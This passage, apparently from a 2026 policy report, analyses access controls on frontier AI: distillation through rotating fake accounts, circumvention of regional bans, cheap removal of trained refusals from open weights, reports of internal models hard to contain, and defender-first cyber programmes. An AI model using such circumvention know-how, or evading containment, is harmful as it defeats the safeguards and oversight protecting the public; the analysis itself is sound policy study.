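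Outsiders can't check most of the attributions. Anthropic has at least described its evidence, including technical data about requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and says industry partners saw some of the same actors. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence linking a "core cluster" of its case to Moonshot. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. The agencies' advisory supports the attributions, though it isn't clear how much of it rests on information from the same companies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome and has long supported tighter export controls.

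The dispute mixes up two claims. One is that a company collected a rival's outputs through false accounts, and the provider's logs are good evidence for that. The other is that those outputs explain why the company's model is good, which a count of exchanges can't establish. The ministry argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is weaker if collection is fast, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Training on the collected outputs still takes time, though, and Kimi K3 could have benefited from both Claude's outputs and Moonshot's own research.

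### The developer's own staff and agents

Customer tiers don't bind the company that sets them. Its employees can test a model, write code with it and use it to run research agents before any customer has access. The company can restrict its staff with internal permissions and logs, but it can also waive its own rules, and outsiders may never find out.

This gap grows when a developer holds back a model for safety reasons. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their companies could release the strongest ones safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

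Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be the strictest possible tier for customers, but the developer's own employees and agents would still have the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

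Executive Order 14409 does not limit what a developer does with a model before release. A developer that never plans to release a model also has little reason to ask for the voluntary review.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would cover developers' internal use of their own models. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

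The wait is an access rule that restricts the developer's own use of a model for AI research. It would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model influenced its successor, for instance by writing code that the developer doesn't fully check. It would also slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next.

The rule's effect would depend on how the law defined "much stronger" and "helps build". A developer that improved its model in small steps might never trigger the wait, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed the wait. An agent that designs a new training method plainly helps build a model, but so, arguably, does one that repairs the company's data storage or summarises research for an engineer. A narrow definition of "helps build" would leave most of this help unrestricted, while a broad one would keep the model out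 of nearly all the company's technical work.

Someone would also have to check compliance. The developer's servers can count how many tokens each model processes and for which project, but the developer controls both the counter and the project labels. An evaluator with access to the raw records could compare them with what staff say they are doing. Records from the chips could be a further check.

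Even perfect compliance would leave some risks. During the wait, the model might still behave dangerously in tests, and someone could still steal its weights. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves established companies. Large developers can afford a wait and a team of evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, but this rule would most burden whichever company had the strongest model.

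### When an imperfect barrier is still worth having

Defenders of a barrier that people can get round usually argue that it still makes misuse harder and leaves evidence. The cases from 2026 give some support to both claims, but only for certain actors.

The best example of a successful barrier is Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cyber abilities, which Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. The barrier protected Fable, but Zhipu's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers can use.

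In a similar case in biology, a researcher in an unsupported region got around Anthropic's regional ban while planning work on a bird flu virus with increased pandemic potential. The biology safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models still limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help.

Alibaba's case is much less encouraging. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. According to Just Security, replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours in the campaigns disclosed in February. Anthropic later reported 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign. If its June count was complete for the period it covered, at least 122 million of these came in the eight weeks after 5 June. Either the June count missed many exchanges, or the campaign grew after Anthropic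 detected it.

The price of the service is not a major obstacle for such an organisation. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $3 million. Long inputs could multiply that several times, but a company of Alibaba's size could still afford it. A barrier hinders such a company more when it makes the outputs worse, as Fable's safeguards did for Zhipu, or delays the project until a better model has overtaken it.

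The expense and effort of getting access matter much more to a person acting alone than to an organised group. Someone who is briefly angry, or curious about a dangerous request, may give up at an identity check that a group would treat as a routine expense. Someone using a stolen API key doesn't pay for the usage.

Evidence helps only if somebody can act on it. An identified customer can lose an account, a contract or a job, and a domestic criminal can go to prison. A company in China that appears in an American developer's logs faces bans and bad publicity, and perhaps sanctions. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. The logs can still help a provider improve its safeguards and warn its competitors, which OpenAI says it did through the Frontier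 Model Forum, an industry body.

Once someone steals a model's weights, customer tiers no longer have either effect. Good security makes the theft harder and may record how it happened. A state that trains and runs its own models never faces the barrier.

The developer could record its own use more completely than anyone else's. Those records will deter careless employees if managers read them. They will constrain the company only if evaluators or officials can also read them and can act when the company breaks its own rules.

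## What happens when comparable models can be downloaded?

On 4 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone whom Anthropic or OpenAI had turned away could now download a model that matched the two-month-old Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days earlier. Other leading open models are also Chinese, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (Zhipu) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

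When an open model becomes as capable as a hosted one, the access rules on the hosted model still work, but they protect less because the people they shut out can use the open model instead.

### Controls that end and controls that survive

A developer that publishes weights gives up a host's powers permanently, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out. Other controls survive to some degree:

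| Control | What happens once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|
| Closing accounts, limiting use, keeping records | Ends, unless the copy runs at a hosting company |
| Screening requests and answers | Ends, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Ends; the developer can only publish a newer version |
| Trained refusals | Come with the weights, but users can remove them |
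| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Lasts longer, but users can supply the knowledge |
| Licence terms | Survive, mainly against companies worth suing |
| Rules on repositories | Survive for that website, but not for copies elsewhere |
| Checks on customers who rent chips | Survive for models too large to run at home |
| Criminal law | Survives |

Rules on hosting companies are probably the most useful of these. They run open models for paying customers, so they have customer accounts, measure usage and can usually see the text of each request. A government could require them to verify customers and screen requests, just as it could with Anthropic. Moonshot is also a host, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that it can keep selling access to Kimi K3 after other companies start hosting the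 model.

Repositories, the websites that host model weights for download, can remove a model or ask users to identify themselves first. Toh and Jain write that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of original releases. A repository that removed one release would also have to find its altered versions, and people who already had copies could upload them elsewhere.

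Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue a business that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to deter an extortion gang.

Criminal law applies no matter which model an attacker uses. An intruder with an open model still has to enter somebody's network, where the victim may notice, and someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials. But these checks come late, and investigators can't ask a provider for the attacker's account history if the model ran on the attacker's own machine.

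### A personal computer or a data centre

To run a model, a machine needs enough memory to hold its weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, which requires fairly heavy compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. A good home graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone would take ten of them. Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, would take about 16 gigabytes at the same compression and could run on the home card.

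Most people who want to use Kimi K3 therefore have to rent chips or pay a hosting company. A government could control access through these companies, but the proposed identity checks for cloud companies would miss such customers because the checks only start at the scale of a frontier training run. A customer who rents ten or twenty chips to run a finished model looks like any other small business customer.

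The obstacle also shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a model comparable to Claude Fable 5.2 could run on a home computer by about November 2027. No host or cloud company would then have a record of its use.

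### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training becomes part of the weights. Early studies found that others could undo it cheaply. Lermen and colleagues, whose research Toh and Jain review, removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. That model is now far behind the frontier, but newer models have the same weakness. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), states that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist manipulative prompts.

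Downloadable models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, refused most openly malicious requests when CAISI tested it, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent without revealing bad intent. Even unmodified, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

More durable safeguards try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, so that further training has less to restore. The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and AISI. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

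Filtering is progress, but it leaves large gaps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and larger models may work out more of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the skills needed to exploit them. AISI itself judged in July that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

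### How far behind are the open models?

The lag between closed and open models depends on how evaluators define it. Raschka takes an open model's score on a public index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. By this method, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out.

Epoch AI instead calculated the lag for each day from January to May 2026 and found an average of four months. It used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

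Epoch has a separate index for cybersecurity, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI and CAISI run their own tests. The latest results are in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

| Ability | Evaluator | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 by 3 December |
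| Overall | Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Overall | Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | 4 months on average; 6 by the stricter test |
| Overall | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber | AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

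The December result matters most for access rules, because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted customers. AISI tested Kimi and Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

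There were too few attempts to show which model is better. The networks also had no human defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. Neither model got through AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed by early December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's frontier closed models in 2027.

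Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Unreleased models matter for judging who is ahead in research, but much less for judging access rules, because customers can't misuse models they aren't offered.

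None of these evaluators gives a lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI says not to infer anything about other abilities from its cyber results. A government that wanted to time its biology rules by the lag would first have to measure it.

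### Can access rules lengthen the lag?

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests in July than on cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reported that it did not run code of its own choosing on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20.

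The Decoder offers an explanation that assumes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, as US officials allege. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive cyber requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of that work. On this account, safeguards on a hosted model also delay open models trained on its outputs.

The explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's report that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills, but Moonshot might equally have put less effort into cybersecurity. If the safeguards did hold Moonshot back, they did so only briefly, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within months. AISI used different tests in December, though, so the two results don't show exactly how much Kimi improved.

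### What is a three-month or nine-month lead worth?

A simple calculation puts a limit on what screening a closed model can achieve before an open one catches up. Let m be the harm per month that people would do with the closed model if nobody screened its use, counting only harm that they couldn't do with models already available. Let e be the share of this harm that screening prevents, and L the number of months until an equivalent open model appears. Then

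direct benefit ≤ e × m × L

Suppose a new model would add ten serious attacks a month. The table shows the largest number of attacks that screening could prevent during the lead:

| Share prevented | L = 3 months | L = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 27 |
| 60% | 18 | 54 |
| 100% | 30 | 90 |

Flawless screening with a three-month lead prevents 30 attacks, while screening that misses 40% of attacks prevents 54 if the lead is nine months. Once screening works reasonably well, a longer lead can therefore prevent more attacks than better screening. By recent measurements, the lead is about three months for overall ability and four to seven months for cybersecurity.

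The direct benefit may be smaller than the formula's limit because some attackers stopped by screening will wait for the open model. If half of the 18 attacks in the three-month case happen anyway in the fourth month, screening has prevented nine and delayed the other nine. Attackers may also switch to another company's hosted model with weaker safeguards, so e has to be the share of harm that screening prevents after accounting for such switching.

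The formula also leaves out benefits that continue after the open model arrives. Not everyone who would misuse a chatbot can set up a model with trillions of parameters. If 30% of would-be attackers can't or won't switch, screening at 60% keeps preventing 1.8 attacks a month, or nearly 22 over the next year, which is more than the 18 it prevented during the three-month lead. Open models are cheaper, however. In AISI's July tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The lower price may lead some people to attempt attacks that they wouldn't have paid to attempt with a closed model.

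The time that restricted access gives defenders to prepare may be worth more than its direct benefit, but only if they use it. If the open model would bring ten attacks a month for a year, and early warning lets defenders block a quarter of them, they would prevent 30 attacks.

The formula covers a single model, but developers release new ones while open models catch up with the older ones. Suppose a new closed model appears every three months and each adds another ten attacks a month. If open models lag by nine months, three closed models have no open equivalent at any moment, and screening at 60% prevents 18 attacks a month for as long as the pattern lasts. With a three-month lag, it prevents six. Access rules can therefore be useful indefinitely, even though restricting any one model helps only temporarily.

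An average rate is also a poor measure of some harms. For a biological weapon, m would be the small probability of an attack in a given month multiplied by an enormous number of casualties. Nobody can estimate m well enough to tell whether a three-month delay would save many lives or make no difference because no one was going to attempt an attack.

### Why no government can recall a published model

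In June, the US Commerce Department took two models off the market with a letter to Anthropic, which was possible because Anthropic controlled every copy in use. It could not do this to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights can be downloaded. The US government could forbid American repositories and hosts to offer the model and American companies to use it. That would affect many ordinary users, but someone in São Paulo who already had the weights could keep using them. China could order Moonshot to stop distributing the model, but it couldn't delete the copy in São Paulo either, and its draft export controls exempt technology that is already public.

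A rule against open release by American developers has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't cover foreign models. When Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available with a score of 337. If the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone willing to use a Chinese model could still have had a higher-scoring one, so L in the formula would have been zero. Ansari cites a related argument that restricting access to open weights without also controlling hardware simply moves the risk elsewhere.

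The same reasoning supports restricting a model that is well ahead of every open one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and if Anthropic published its weights now, attackers would gain an ability months before they could get it from Moonshot. So a national rule can make a difference for models more capable than the best foreign open model, but very little for the rest. Officials would have to compare models field by field, since one with a lower overall score might still be better at designing viruses.

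The United States has not adopted such a rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The case for open release

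A user who has the weights can run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. A hospital, for example, can use it without patients' records leaving the building. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model within hours, whereas a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines needed nobody's permission to keep using it. Criminals gain the same independence, and there is no way to release weights that lets hospitals keep their copies while criminals lose theirs. The case for releasing a model's weights therefore depends on how dangerous that model is.

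Supporters of restrictions can point out that many of the examples involve small models, which a rule for frontier models would not affect. Mozilla, for instance, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model on a phone. But some of the value comes from models near the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Businesses that now get this work done cheaply would lose money under a ban, and the closed developers would face less competition.

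Open weights also help safety researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. AISI has a team whose work depends partly on this. Developers could let vetted researchers use the weights in a secure facility, but a small university group or a critic of the developer might not be given access. Even with open weights, researchers may lack information about how a model was trained. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

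Whether open models help defenders is harder to settle. Hugging Face, which runs a large model repository, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His point is strong for organisations with old software and few security staff, which a capable, low-cost attacker would look for. It is weaker for a company such as Hugging Face, which could deploy an open model immediately.

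In 2024, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. Two years later, there is more evidence of what open models can do. One downloadable model now matches a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell to the public without safeguards. There is still much less evidence of how much additional harm open models have caused, which is the harm a ban would have to prevent.

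### Options short of a general ban

A developer could withhold only the most dangerous capabilities. It might, for instance, filter material about biology out of an open model's training data and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through an account. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness. The main objection is that dangerous abilities can emerge from general ones, as when Anthropic's models outperformed specialised software at a virus-design task that nobody had trained them for. Withholding probably works best when the danger comes from specialised knowledge and worst when it comes from programming skill.

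Developers could also wait before publishing weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and AISI and CAISI ran their preliminary tests in between. Eleven days is long enough to get preliminary results but not to fix many of the problems they reveal. A longer wait would extend L directly, but honest users would have to wait too, and the developer would have to be willing to cancel the release if the tests went badly.

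An international agreement could set such a waiting period or limit what anyone publishes. It would be easier to verify than an agreement on secret training runs, because everyone can see a published model. Only a few companies can train models near the frontier, so most countries' signatures would matter little at first. But inspectors would discover a violation only after it was irreversible, and a single release would defeat the limit. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which their government would have to override. An agreement that only slowed releases would still help, since in the example a lag of nine months instead of three triples the direct benefit.

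Rules for hosts need less cooperation. They would apply between the release of a large open model and the arrival of an equivalent that runs on home computers. Suppose an open model appears after three months, the home version takes nine more, and screening by hosts and cloud companies prevents 30% of attacks in between. At ten attacks a month, that screening would prevent 27 attacks, compared with 18 prevented by the closed model's own screening. The example assumes 30%, rather than the closed model's 60%, because some attackers would use hosts in countries without such rules or buy their own chips. Cloud companies might also have to inspect what their customers run, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

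Stronger defences work against every model, wherever it comes from, and the repairs can be specific. For example, the makers of Firefox publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update. In an October study by Epoch, GLM-5.3 used that interval to turn fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker can shorten the interval without knowing who the attackers are or which model they use. A hospital that installs its updates months late would still be exposed, and an open model would make attacking it cheaper.

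## Does giving defenders access first reduce harm?

Anthropic and OpenAI give their strongest hacking models to vetted defenders first, so defenders can fix software before attackers have models as good. In 2026 this worked well for companies that searched their own code. But in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, Claude models found flaws much faster than people fixed them.

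### The case for differential access

The fullest statement of the idea is *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It calls the strategy "differential access" and describes three approaches for increasingly dangerous capabilities. Under Promote Access, developers spread low-risk tools widely and encourage important defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, they control who gets medium-risk tools and give certain defenders priority. Even under Deny by Default, the strictest approach, defenders come first so that they can prepare for when adversaries have similar tools.

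The strategy reduces harm only if four things are true:

1. Defenders get a useful capability before attackers do.
2. They find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used.
3. Somebody repairs the flaws, and users install the repairs, before attackers catch up.
4. The capability and the list of unrepaired flaws do not leak.

Losses at each stage compound. If defenders find 60% of the flaws that attackers would have used, maintainers repair half of those in time, and users install half of the repairs in time, giving defenders access first protects against 15% of the flaws.

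### How much of a head start did defenders get?

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. Anthropic reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the public model Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference suggests that the restricted model was also better at finding flaws.

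Business customers also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some of the year's defensive work would therefore have happened without any restricted tier.

Defenders' lead lasts for months rather than years. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* found that most assessments expected China to develop similar capabilities in just under a year, if it didn't have them already. By December, a downloadable Chinese model had matched Claude Mythos 5 on some simulated networks. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last.

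### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Nobody can directly observe whether giving defenders access first reduces harm. The closest evidence comes from cases where researchers found the same flaw independently. The security firm VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In September, Garrity (2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainer.

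Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates. VulnCheck takes these as a sign that others are finding the flaws first, but some may be flaws that Claude reported twice, since Anthropic merges repeated entries. Still, if separate teams of defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too.

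### Reports pile up faster than repairs

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for each stage of its work on open-source software. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The maintainer received a report, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
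| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a repair | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower number of repairs, counting 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

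*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the two counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a repair, while only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixed entries than in early September, but Anthropic's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Maintainers therefore released about 200 repairs in those two months, while receiving nearly 2,800 new reports.

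Many of those reports were too recent for anyone to expect a repair, since the software industry usually allows 90 days. But even if all 629 repairs were for the roughly 2,300 reports that maintainers already had in early September, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic's explanation was that the 90 days had barely begun, that it was probably missing some unannounced patches, and that Mythos Preview was adding to an already overloaded system.

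Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic began letting projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moved work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have published 34 of the reports they received. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, as Cornelißen notes, so attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

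Claude also seems to rate too many findings as urgent. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers did so for 51.3%. Outside security firms agreed with Claude's exact rating 88% of the time. Anthropic points out that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see. That is a fair explanation, but volunteers still have to read a report marked urgent before they can downgrade it.

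AI can write patches for software flaws as well as find the flaws, but it is not yet reliable enough to clear the backlog unsupervised. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards for vetted users, to repair six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Because the six flaws were hard cases, the results may understate how well the models repair routine flaws, and newer models have since come out.

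The ledger leaves out the flaws companies fix in their own products, where Glasswing probably did best. A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't need to persuade anyone outside the company to fix it. VulnCheck's figures are therefore good evidence of a bottleneck in open-source software but weak evidence about the programme as a whole. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data.

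### One flaw from discovery to installed repair

Ghost is an open-source program for publishing websites. In February 2026, before Glasswing began, Claude found a critical flaw in it that let an outsider take control of a site's articles. The dates in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* show that the repair itself was very quick:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
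| 15 February | Claude finds the flaw; Anthropic reports it and the maintainer replies | 0 |
| 16 February | Ghost releases a repair | 1 |
| 19 February | The flaw becomes public | 4 |
| 7 May | A security firm detects attacks on sites without the repair | 81 |
| 3 June | Anthropic publishes its full report | 108 |

*Ghost CMS flaw abused to push ClickFix attacks on hundreds of sites* (Paganini, 2026) gives the date the flaw became public. QiAnXin XLab, the Chinese security firm that detected the attacks, describes them in *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026). The attackers added code to articles to show visitors a fake "prove you are human" page that tricked them into installing malicious software. They compromised more than 700 sites, including those of universities and financial technology firms, according to The Hacker News (2026).

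Defenders had a lead of about eleven weeks but lost it because site owners didn't install the repair once it was ready. A follow-up in June found 17 sites that had later updated to the latest version but were still compromised, with the attackers' code in their articles. Their owners also needed to clean the articles and replace the key the attackers had stolen.

Anthropic's full report can't have prompted these attacks, because it came out nearly four weeks after XLab detected them. The attackers may have studied the February fix or the public notice, or found the flaw themselves.

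### When a repair helps attackers

Releasing a repair can reveal a flaw that attackers would otherwise have missed. Let q be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, k the chance that they work it out from the repair, and u the share of users who haven't installed the repair by then. If the harm is proportional to the number of exposed users, finding and repairing the flaw reduces expected harm when

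k × u < q

Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of working out the flaw from the repair, and 30% of users update too late. The left side is then 50% × 30% = 15%. If attackers had a 40% chance of finding the flaw anyway, the repair cuts the expected harm by more than half. If they had only a 10% chance, it increases the expected harm by half. If only 10% of users update too late, the left side drops to 5%, and the repair reduces expected harm in both cases.

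The calculation understates the benefit of repairs in one way, because attackers who find a flaw in secret can use it for longer before anyone responds. It also treats q as fixed, but better models will raise it. A flaw that no attacker could find in April may be easy to find by December. This favours early repair, but it also means that a programme that pays for finding flaws but not for installing updates could leave users who are slow to update worse off.

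### What the record numbers say about cause

*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws on 13 October, more than in any earlier full year. The previous annual record was 1,261, in 2020. When the fixes came out, attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws. Microsoft attributes the high number of discoveries to large language models.

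This is strong evidence that AI helps a large company find and repair flaws. It is much weaker evidence about restricted access, because the total doesn't separate flaws that restricted models found from those that public ones could have found. The total also includes every repair Microsoft released, whether or not customers installed it. Krebs reports that security experts warn such large batches put extra strain on the corporate security teams that have to install them.

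Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws across all software by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. It also reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws and fewer than 700 of the 2025 flaws. The figures don't show what caused the increase. Attackers may be using AI too, or public records may be giving them more flaws to choose from.

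VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, one of them the flaw in Ghost. At the general rate, they would have exploited about six, and two or fewer would happen by chance roughly one time in twenty. VulnCheck treats the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if Glasswing were working, because attackers get little use from a flaw that everyone has already repaired. A better test would compare attacks on programs that defenders had searched with a restricted model with attacks on similar programs not searched this way.

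### The risk of a leak

Each new partner can protect more software but also adds people who might lose a password or pass something on. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of a leak each year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200, about the number that had access to Mythos by June. The report that a China-linked group had gained access rests on a single source, so there is little public evidence of how often unauthorised access has happened.

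Anthropic can't undo the theft of a list of unrepaired flaws the way it can close a compromised account. It acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. The public ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each unreported flaw, which reveals nothing about the flaw but wouldn't protect the original files from a break-in. Slower repairs make those files more useful to an attacker.

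### Defenders outside the programme

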